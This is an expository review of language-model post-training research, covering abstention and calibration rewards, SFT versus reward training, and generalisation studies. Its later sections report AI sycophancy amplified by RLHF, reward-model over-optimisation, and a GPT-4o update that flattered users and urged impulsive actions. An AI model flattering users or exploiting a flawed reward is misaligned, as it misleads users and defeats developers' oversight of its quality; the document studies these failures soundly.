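Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, found that demonstrations can teach a model to admit what it does not know. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,600 examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. In some of these, the right response was "I don't know" followed by an explanation of what was missing. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions of which about 30% were unanswerable. On the unanswerable questions, abstaining scored 0.3 and a correct explanation added 0.7. On answerable questions, a right answer scored 1, a wrong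 answer 0, and "I don't know" −1.

| Model | Right, answerable questions (%) | Abstained, answerable questions (%) | Abstained, unanswerable questions (%) | Abstained and explained correctly, unanswerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| SFT | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| SFT with extra demonstrations | 47.1 | 24.1 | 78.4 | 63.6 |
| SFT, then reward training | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
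| Same, with no unanswerable questions in reward training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Same, with no cost for abstaining on answerable questions | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |

SFT accounts for most of the improvement. Training on extra demonstrations, which DeepSeek-V3 wrote for the questions used in reward training, made the model abstain more than reward training did, but clearly reduced the number of right answers. Reward training balanced abstention and right answers better, and it did not need another model to write solutions.

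The last row shows how sensitive that balance is. Suppose the model gives a probability u to a question being unanswerable, can explain why if it is, and would answer correctly half the time if it isn't. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward when u exceeds one third if there is no penalty for mistaken abstention, and when u exceeds 0.6 if the penalty is 1. Removing the penalty nearly doubled the number of answerable questions on which the model abstained. This reward also encourages guessing on hard questions, because a wrong answer to an answerable question gets 0 and an honest "I don't know" gets −1. It teaches a model to recognise defective questions, which is a different skill from recognising its own ignorance.

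*Omni-Persona* (Lee et al., 2026) found the same dependence on unanswerable examples in a different task. Models receive profiles of several people, each with a photograph, a voice recording and some text, and answer a question about one person. In about half of the test questions, that person is missing from the profiles and the model should abstain. The original Qwen2.5-Omni-3B abstained on 39.6% of these questions and answered 34.0% of the answerable ones correctly.

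After reward training on answerable questions alone, correct answers rose to 43.0% but correct abstention fell to 0.6%, so rewards for finding the right person did not also teach the model to abstain. The researchers then added unanswerable questions in steps. Once there were about as many of these as answerable ones, correct abstention reached 63.0%, but correct answers had fallen to 24.3%, well below the original model's rate.

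In their main experiment, with six unanswerable questions for every ten answerable ones, reward training raised the rate of correct answers by 2 to 9 points in all four models they trained, but lowered the rate of correct abstention by 4 to 15 points. SFT on 10,000 demonstrations with a similar proportion of unanswerable questions hardly changed either rate in the 3-billion-parameter model. Halving both the reward for correct abstention and the penalty for mistaken abstention, while keeping the mix of questions fixed, cut correct abstention from 28.8% to 8.4%.

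### Getting the first "I don't know"

Reward training can reinforce "I don't know" only if the model sometimes gives that answer. Goldberg foresaw this problem in 2023 and suggested starting with some supervised examples of abstention. Jha and colleagues encountered it when they moved from multiple-choice questions to open-ended mathematics. Before reward training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, although it was told to abstain unless certain. After reward training, it never abstained, and it answered 66% of the problems correctly and 34% incorrectly.

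Jha and colleagues then tried two kinds of preparatory SFT on abstention. One replaced the answers to a random 30% of the questions with "I don't know", regardless of what the model knew, and the other used R-Tuning. After reward training, the random version was right on 35% of the mathematics problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. The R-Tuning version was right on 21%, wrong on 34% and abstained on 44%. At c = 1, neither scores as well as the model that never abstained, because both lost so many right answers. Jha and colleagues attribute R-Tuning's poor result to the mix of examples, which left the model answering "I don't know" about 60% of the time after SFT, and say reward training could not undo the damage.

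Zhang and colleagues also found that their reward method scored lower when R-Tuning came first. Applied directly, it scored 22 points per 100 questions on the Llama model and 21 on Qwen. After R-Tuning, it scored 17 and 18. But these models hardly needed to be taught to abstain first, since the prompt alone made the original Llama model abstain on about 36% of the questions.

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, skipping SFT reduced abstention on unanswerable questions only from 68% to 65%, but it reduced correct explanations of what was missing from 55% to 9%. A model can produce "I don't know" by chance, especially if the prompt mentions it, but it is much less likely to produce a good explanation that way. Demonstrations before reward training therefore seem most useful when the model almost never produces the desired behaviour.

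### Rewarding honest confidence

Abstention reduces a model's uncertainty to two options. A model could instead answer and state how confident it is, and a reward can make honesty about this the best policy. Suppose the model states a confidence s between 0 and 1, and training subtracts the squared difference between s and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is q, the expected penalty is

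q × (1 − s)² + (1 − q) × s² = (s − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The second term does not depend on s, so the penalty is smallest when s = q. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference rather than its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would push the model towards overconfidence.

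The penalty cannot be the whole reward, because a model could avoid it by giving an absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero. Adding 1 for a correct answer fixes this. If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is then q − q × (1 − q), or q², so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in it.

Zhang and colleagues use a version of this penalty, but their models do not state a confidence number. Confidence is instead the average probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. On Natural Questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell after training from 0.32 to 0.19 for the Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.27 for Qwen. Across three question sets and both models, the gap shrank by 31%. Some of this may come from abstention, because the gap is measured only on questions that the model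 answers, so a model that declines its most overconfident cases will look better calibrated. Removing the confidence penalty lowered accuracy on answered questions by only about one percentage point.

Demonstrations can include statements of confidence too, but as with "I don't know", someone must first test the model to measure how often it is right. *Purging the Gray Zone* describes methods that train a model to add "sure" or "unsure" after each answer, and *R-Tuning* found that its models were better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuned ones.

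Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, look for that information inside the network. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B whether a claim it had just written was false. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, correct or retract it, and further probes scored corrections and retractions to supply the reward. The reward was at most 0.65 for a retraction and 0.95 for a correction, so attempting a correction was better only if it was likely to succeed.

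Before training, the model corrected or retracted about 17% of the false claims that the probes caught, and after training about 52%. The complete system, which also generated 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim and inserted the best into the text, reduced false claims by 58%. Without any probes, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims than the original but no fewer claims overall. Most of the benefit therefore depended on running the probes while the model was in use.

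The training also made the model more likely to abandon true claims. The probes wrongly flagged roughly one true claim in each long answer. Before training, the model maintained these claims 29% to 43% of the time, depending on the run, but afterwards it almost never did. Maintaining a claim earned no reward, even when the claim was true, so the model learned to abandon whatever the probes flagged.

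## What reward training adds after good demonstrations

Most pipelines train on demonstrations first and then on rewards, so developers usually have to decide how much to spend on the reward stage rather than which method to use. Studies can inform that decision only if they compare the reward-trained model with the SFT model it started from. A comparison with the pretrained model would include everything learned from the demonstrations in the measured effect of the reward.

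### The early RLHF pipelines

In 2020, OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts, first on summaries the posters had written and then against a reward model built from human comparisons. People preferred the resulting summaries to the posters' own and to those of much larger models trained only with SFT. The models also summarised news articles nearly as well as people, without any fine-tuning on news. But the Reddit data favoured reward training, because nobody paid the posters to write well and a model that imitates hasty summaries can still improve a lot.

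Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced the result. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes how they rebuilt the whole pipeline with the open Pythia models, using four random seeds at each stage and GPT-3.5 to judge the summaries. Summary quality again improved, with larger gains in larger models, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

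Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with the SFT version of their largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. On prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 73.4% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data ranked the models in much the same way, so InstructGPT had not just learned the preferences of its own graders.

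On the Bradley–Terry scale, InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the SFT model is a lead of about 1.0. The same paper shows that a change of demonstrations can matter about as much. It compares the SFT model, which learned from only about 13,000 prompts, with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. Most of these tasks, such as classification, have answers that a program can easily score, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model and the T0 model won 26.8%, which puts them about 0.9 and 1.0 behind. The scale is only a rough guide here, since InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time, rather than the 87% expected if the leads simply added up.

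The reward stage also added new human work, the contractors' rankings. Ouyang and colleagues did not test how much the SFT model would have improved if contractors had put the same effort into writing more demonstrations. The 73.4% therefore measures the combined effect of reward training and a good deal of additional data.

### Llama 2 and the shape of the gain

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that many of the Meta researchers building the chatbot Llama 2-Chat initially preferred demonstrations, because a demonstration gives the model something to learn from at every token. The team set aside millions of third-party examples and commissioned 27,540 careful ones, which worked better. They then checked 180 human-written answers against those of the model fine-tuned on these demonstrations, and found that the model's were often just as good. After that, they put more of their annotation effort into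 comparisons between model answers, and eventually collected about 1.4 million.

The team attributes the success of comparisons to annotators differing a lot when they write and less when they judge. An SFT model learns the whole range of their writing, including the worst of it. A reward model learns to give the worst answers low scores, and training then largely removes them. If 5% of the demonstrations are poor and score 3 points below the others, the SFT optimum gives a poor answer 5% of the time, while the reward-tilted distribution with β = 1 does so about 0.3% of the time.

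A developer could also remove the poor answers by checking the demonstrations more carefully. *Llama 2* also claims that comparisons can lift a model above its best annotator because of the generation–verification gap, which more careful checking could not do. The paper illustrates its case with a chart of reward scores for successive versions of the chatbot, in which the low-scoring answers gradually disappear. That fits the claim that reward training removes poor answers, but it isn't evidence that the best answers surpassed the best human ones.

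Sceptics have used the same chart to argue that RLHF added little, because the SFT model trained on Meta's own annotations scores close to the reward-trained versions and far above a model labelled "Mix". If Mix is the pretrained model, SFT produced most of the improvement. However, the caption describes a shift from SFT models towards RLHF, so Mix is more likely to be an SFT model trained on a mixture of datasets. If so, the chart contains no pretrained model, and the large gap is between worse and better demonstrations. The scores also come from a reward model rather than from people. Reward training aims to raise such scores, so the later versions may look better on the chart than they would to a reader.

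Until the fourth of five versions, Llama 2-Chat's reward training used only rejection sampling, which is not a reinforcement learning algorithm in the usual sense. In these versions, the reward served only to choose which answers became demonstrations. The smaller models learned from the largest model's selected answers.

### Changing the rules after training

A model can do well on the task it was trained for and fail when a detail changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tests for this with a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model has to combine four numbers into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, accuracy under the changed rules rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reward training and fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

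Later studies have reproduced the collapse of SFT under changed rules, but they dispute its cause. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban demonstrations always used the commands up, down, left and right. When the test instructions replaced these words with numbers, letters or symbols, the SFT models solved none of the puzzles.

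The researchers then ran a test in which the instructions asked for numbers, but the program running the puzzle accepted only the old words. Qwen2.5-7B solved 93% of these puzzles by answering with the old words. It could still push the boxes correctly, but it no longer followed a part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

In a second dataset, every example used four random words for the four directions, and the prompt explained what they meant. In a third, the demonstrations included the reasoning that led to each move, and a fourth combined both changes. The table gives the share of puzzles that the Qwen model solved. All the training puzzles had one box on a 6 × 6 grid.

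| Training | Original commands (%) | Numbers as commands (%) | Random symbols as commands (%) | Two boxes, 10 × 10 grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, moves only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 28 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 100 | 40 |
| Reward training after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 55 | 10 |

Varying the commands in the demonstrations fixed how the model responded to new instructions but did not help with harder puzzles. Adding worked reasoning did help with those. Demonstrations with both changes outperformed reward training in every column of the results. This is strong evidence that the collapse came from the data and not from the SFT loss.

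This is weaker evidence that demonstrations can work without rewards. The worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained with rewards on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct attempts. They also list no reward-trained model that was trained on varied commands. Their reward training seems to have gone badly in places, since the reward-trained Llama model solved only 43% of the original puzzles, against 99% for the best SFT version. In the card game, where its training had worked properly, it scored 37% on five-card hands, against 23% for the best SFT version.

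Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, asked when SFT does the damage. They saved a Llama model repeatedly during SFT on the card game and tested each copy under the changed rules. Accuracy peaked at around checkpoint 140 and then declined, while accuracy under the original rules kept rising. They then started reward training from a range of checkpoints up to 1,600. This restored some of the lost accuracy, but only from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, and accuracy rarely passed the early peak. At those checkpoints the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. Outside that range, nearly all its attempts failed or nearly all succeeded, so the algorithm had little to compare.

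The pattern also appeared in a more ordinary pipeline that used SFT on worked mathematics and then reward training on mathematics problems. The table gives the average score on six tests outside mathematics, in areas such as science, safety and following instructions.

| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

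On average, reward training recovered 85% of the lost performance in the larger model and 36% in the smaller one, but recovery varied by benchmark. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the larger model finished at 32.1, above its early peak of 27.7. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions, it had fallen from 61.4 to 52.1 during SFT and recovered only to 52.3.

If Jin and colleagues are right, a developer could skip the repair by stopping SFT at the peak. But the developer cannot find the peak from the loss on the training task, and cannot test for it without knowing which rules will change. Without that knowledge, a reward stage would still be worth having even if it only restored what SFT had damaged.

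### How many solutions SFT gets to see

Comparisons between SFT and reward training usually give both methods the same questions. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that this is not the same as giving them equal data. In their setup, the model generated eight answers to every question during reward training, while SFT used one correct answer per question.

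Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reward training raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one correct solution per question matched reward training in mathematics but fell short on the other tests. The researchers then enlarged the SFT dataset. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reward training had produced, SFT came close to the reward-trained model on the other tests. When they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, so that both methods used the same total number of solutions, SFT did about as well as reward training or better.

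Hou and colleagues suggest that imitating wrong answers, surprisingly, helps because many of them contain correct intermediate steps. In another analysis that supports this explanation, they had a language model label the methods used in the solutions and found 138, a few common and most rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used them more often on unrelated questions and solved more questions with them. The researchers also proved, for a simplified neural network, that SFT on too few methods generalises worse than reward training but catches up as the data cover more methods.

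SFT on solutions written by the reward-trained version of the same model also worked better than SFT on solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. A mixture of the two worked best, and at full size the best mixture took 90% of its solutions from the reward-trained model. The SFT model trained on that mixture outperformed the reward-trained model on the general tests, but it could not have been made without reward training. As with Lin and colleagues' worked reasoning, the experiment shows that demonstrations can pass on what a model learned through reward training, as we would expect from the equivalence between rewards and distributions, but it does not show that the model would have learned the same things through SFT alone.

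Some of these differences may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2%, the reward-trained model 45.7%, and the model trained on single Qwen3-14B solutions 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%. A model that scores 1.1% is probably failing to give its answer in a format the scoring program can process, so part of what looks like generalisation may be learning to end with a clear answer.

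### When the demonstrations are nearly perfect

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) tried to isolate what the reward stage contributes. They built 1,877 artificial tasks in which a model reads the settings and logs of a faulty training job, names the fault, calculates some quantities and corrects the settings. A program checks each part and gives partial credit. The researchers had planned to compare SFT with reward training directly, but in a pilot run a model trained on 1,200 demonstrations nearly solved the benchmark, and fifteen steps of reward training had no visible effect. Before the main run, they recorded in writing that they would instead measure what reward training adds after SFT.

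The main run used Qwen2.5-3B and 60 steps of GRPO. The table gives the average score out of 100. The second group of tasks uses wordings and variants held out of all training.

| Training | Hard tasks | Held-back variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| SFT | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| SFT, then reward training | 83.0 | 85.8 |
| Reward training alone | 32.5 | 37.0 |

For the main test, Sagtani and Garg used only tasks involving calculations or interacting faults, where they expected reward training to help most. On the hard tasks it added 0.22 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.51, so the effect may be zero. On the held-back variants it added 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. Even this small gain is uncertain, because the intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for chance variation in a single training run, and another run could easily move the result by a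 few hundredths of a point.

The SFT model still had 17 points to gain on the hard tasks, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain the result. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks where it had not yet scored full marks, all three attempts received the same score, apparently because the model missed the same part each time. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical scores. Training on demonstrations had removed the model's occasional errors and left its consistent ones. Sagtani and Garg predict that reward training will add more where the remaining errors are random, but they have not yet tested this.

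Two features of the design favour SFT. The demonstrations were the benchmark's own correct answers, which are better than most developers could buy. The reward stage was also tiny. The model trained on 7,680 answers in total, at 128 per step, and the whole study cost $8.69 in computing. The study shows that a short reward stage can add almost nothing after excellent demonstrations, so a developer should measure its effect before paying for a longer one.

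### Stage by stage in a current pipeline

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes reward training on a much larger scale. The team starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and trains it with SFT and then seven reward stages in a row. At first, a single step of the coding stage used 8,192 answers, more than Sagtani and Garg used in their entire run.

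The SFT stage was also large, with 9 million examples from public datasets. The SFT model already beat GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's finished model from the same base, on two instruction-following tests and two sets of competition mathematics problems. It trailed only on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The table shows what each later stage added on the tests it was meant to improve.

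| Reward stage | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA (science questions) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instructions | IFBench (exact constraints) | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| Instructions | Multi-challenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | Tau2-Retail (customer service with tools) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
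| Search agent | BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| Human preferences | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

The gains range from 2 to 25 points, many times what Sagtani and Garg found. They are largest where the starting score was low or the demonstrations seem to have taught least. The score on competition mathematics, about 90% for the SFT model, fell by almost 3 points in the reasoning stage. Chang and colleagues regard this as noise because repeated tests of the same model differed by as much as 4.6 points.

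Not every gain lasted. By the end of the coding stage, the GPQA score had fallen to 67.9, lower than at the start of the reasoning stage, though the final model scored 75.6. The software-repair score ended at 65.6, the same as before the coding-agent stage. Each stage changes the same network, so a stage's effect on its own target may not persist in the final model.

These figures compare the value of rewards and demonstrations no more cleanly than the older ones. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation, and many of their SFT examples came from models such as DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with rewards. Part of what appears as SFT's contribution in the table of stages therefore comes from reward training that another company had already done.

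The pipeline is better evidence about where to use rewards. For the reasoning stage, the researchers removed questions that the model already solved more than 80% of the time and those it never solved. They also removed questions that a strong teacher model could not solve, because some of those had faulty answers. They think this selection contributed more to the stage's success than the details of the algorithm did. The selection also avoids the situation in Sagtani and Garg's experiment, where repeated attempts at a task tended to earn the same score.

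### Finding new behaviour or making rare behaviour common

A reward stage can raise a model's score in two ways. It can make the model reliable at something it already managed now and then, or it can lead the model to something it practically never did. Verma takes a side in a chapter title, "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". Researchers usually investigate the question by giving a model several attempts. The measure pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If it has a probability p of solving a question, then

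pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a question 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 83%. If training raises the success rate of a single attempt (pass@1) to 60%, pass@1 has gone up by 40 percentage points but pass@8 by only 17, because eight attempts were usually enough before. A large gain in pass@1 with a small gain in pass@8 is therefore a sign that training has mostly made existing successes more reliable.

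Rufus-Air's coding stage fits that description. It raised pass@1 by 7.3 points and pass@8 by 2.3, from 85.1% to 87.4%. The rise in pass@8 does not necessarily mean that the model gained new abilities. If it solved a problem once in a hundred attempts before training and once in ten afterwards, its pass@8 on that problem would rise from 8% to 57%, even though it could already solve the problem before training.

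Chang and colleagues, however, report that questions the model had failed in every attempt kept becoming solvable as the reasoning stage went on. The stage started with only questions the model had solved at least once, and each step skipped questions on which all sixteen attempts failed. As the model improved on other questions, it began to solve some of the skipped ones, which then entered the training. This is a plausible route to new abilities, since a technique learned on one problem can make a harder one solvable.

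But sixteen failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a question. A model with a 10% chance of solving it on each try has a 19% chance of failing sixteen times in a row. To show that the starting model couldn't succeed, researchers would have to sample it thousands of times on the same question, and even 10,000 failures would be consistent with a success rate of about 3 in 10,000. Since language models give almost every text some probability, the dispute is partly about how rare a behaviour has to be before it counts as absent.

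For training, the number of attempts that a developer can afford is what matters. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, work out how often a question gives group-based training anything to learn from. With a pass-or-fail reward and G attempts, the probability of getting both successes and failures is

P(mixed) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

When a model attempts a question eight times, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 99% if its success rate on that question is 50%, 34% if the rate is 5%, and 0.8% if the rate is 0.1%.

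Partial credit can help with solutions this rare. Suppose a proof needs three unusual steps, each of which the model takes 1% of the time. If only the finished proof is rewarded, the model has to take all three steps in the same attempt, which happens once in a million attempts. If the checker rewards each correct step, the model can learn the steps one at a time, and each takes only about a hundred attempts to find. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot learned its backflip in a similar way, by small improvements on random movement, because people could tell which of two failed attempts was closer to a backflip. That is the clearest case of reward training producing something entirely new. But partial credit doesn't always work. Sagtani and Garg offered it too, and their model learned very little without demonstrations.

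More varied demonstrations can also make rare solutions easier for reward training to find. Zhang, Wu and Li selected two sets of equal size from the same pool of correct solutions, one with many different kinds of reasoning and one with solutions that resembled each other. They fine-tuned OLMo3-7B, an open model, on each set, then gave both versions the same reward training on 384 kinds of puzzle. On the 321 kinds that fine-tuning had not covered, the version trained on varied demonstrations scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8. It solved 1,133 questions that the other version missed, and missed 53 that the other version solved.

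Both versions had practised on all those puzzles during reward training. If reward training could discover good solutions on its own, it should have made up for the narrower start, but in this run it didn't. The advantage also held on puzzles harder than any in either stage of training. These are single runs, but smaller gains appeared on ten mathematics tests. There, one model had written all the candidate solutions, so the variety did not have to come from several teachers.

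The explanation seems to be how often the model could learn at all. Before reward training, the researchers gave two OLMo3-7B models, one fine-tuned on varied mathematics solutions and the other on similar ones, eight attempts each at 64 problems. The model trained on varied solutions had a slightly lower average score, but it had both successes and failures on 55% of the problems, against 47% for the other. The difference is only five problems, but it suggests that the SFT model with the best score is not always the best starting point for reward training.

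## What happens when the reward is wrong

Reward training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether or not they deserve their scores. A reward model may mispredict which answer its raters would have chosen, or correctly predict that they would choose a bad one. A program that checks answers can accept wrong ones. Collecting more comparisons helps a reward model predict its raters' choices but doesn't correct the raters' own mistakes, and training can make those mistakes much more common in the trained model's answers than they were in the raters' choices.

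### How training amplifies a small preference

The clearest example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it does. A model can agree, or it can explain that muscle and fat are different tissues. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how KL-penalised training changes the share of answers that agree. Their formula covers any behaviour. If g is 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for all others, then

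share after training − share before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the reference model's answers, and it is positive if answers that show the behaviour tend to have higher exp(r/β). Z is the average of exp(r/β), the same normaliser as in the reward-tilted distribution. The formula above uses β for the penalty weight, but the paper uses it for the inverse of that weight, so a larger β in the paper means more drift.

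For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance is

p × (1 − p) × (average of exp(r/β) with the behaviour − average without it)

where p is the share before training. Suppose the reference model agrees with the muscle myth 40% of the time, and that agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction a reward of 0.5. With β = 1, the two averages are 2.72 and 1.65, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.07, or about 0.26. Dividing by Z gives a rise of 12 percentage points.

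| β | Covariance | Z | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 2.08 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 4.59 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 11.33 | 26.27 | 83% |

The rows share the same reward and differ only in the strength of the penalty for drifting. With a weak penalty, a model that usually corrected the user starts usually agreeing with them.

Because of the factor p × (1 − p), agreement changes less when p is close to 0 or 1. If the reference model agreed with the myth only 1% of the time, agreement at β = 0.25 would reach about 7%. Better knowledge therefore protects somewhat against sycophancy, even when the reward is unchanged.

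### Where the preference comes from

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. In the example, this modest preference is enough to produce a model that agrees 83% of the time. The gap can come only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, because a choice between two agreeing answers doesn't show whether agreement is better than correction.

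The share of comparisons that agreement wins does not always predict whether training will make agreement more common. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are absurd and win 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the absurd answers lose so often that the average reward for agreeing is slightly below the reward for correcting. With a very strong KL penalty, training would make agreement a little rarer. With β = 1, it would raise agreement from 40% to 47%, because training removes the absurd answers and makes the plausible ones more common. Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction of the change can depend on β in this way, so a test of a lightly trained model may not predict the effect of longer training.

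Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they hold the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person is most likely to hold the belief it expresses.

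Researchers have measured how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took trivia and reasoning questions from a test of sycophancy, most of which included a mistaken hint from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting ones.

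The researchers then took a model that had gone through SFT but no reward training, and used best-of-N to pick the highest-scoring of N answers to each prompt. A larger N made agreement more common on prompts where the reward model had favoured it, and rarer on the others. After full RLHF, the same model was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT version.

The measured gap matches the direction of change, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The agreeing answers came from a model told never to correct the user, and the correcting answers from one told to put accuracy first, so the two groups may also differ in tone. One prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and it is hard to say what would count as a correction. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so they had not simply learned that agreement is good.

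### Pushing a reward model too far

Reward models also make errors that their raters did not make. A reward model may be accurate on ordinary answers but overrate a few unusual ones, and training tends to teach the language model to produce those. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked how the large one scored its answers.

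The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. For best-of-N, a simple formula fits the large model's score:

true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the size of the small reward model and its data. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 147 answers. Keeping the best of 60,000 would lower it to 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its prediction for 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, although it drifted much further from the starting model for the same gain.

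Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped considerably.

The original experiment gave no clear rule for how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true quality grows roughly as

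√(the smaller of log M and K)

The reasoning is like that for picking the best of many random draws. The best of a thousand draws is better than the best of a hundred, but not by much, and a judge who has compared only a hundred of them cannot reliably pick out the best of a thousand. The formula closely fitted experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. If data are the bottleneck, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 25%. A developer should also increase the allowed drift only with the logarithm of the amount of data, because drift beyond that point brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

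Methods that learn directly from comparisons, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

The two experiments that replaced human raters with a large reward model treated its scores as the truth. They therefore show how far a small reward model departs from the large one, but not how far human judgment departs from what is true or useful. Sycophancy can come entirely from errors in human judgment, in which case even a reward model that copied the raters perfectly would favor sycophantic answers.

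### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million.

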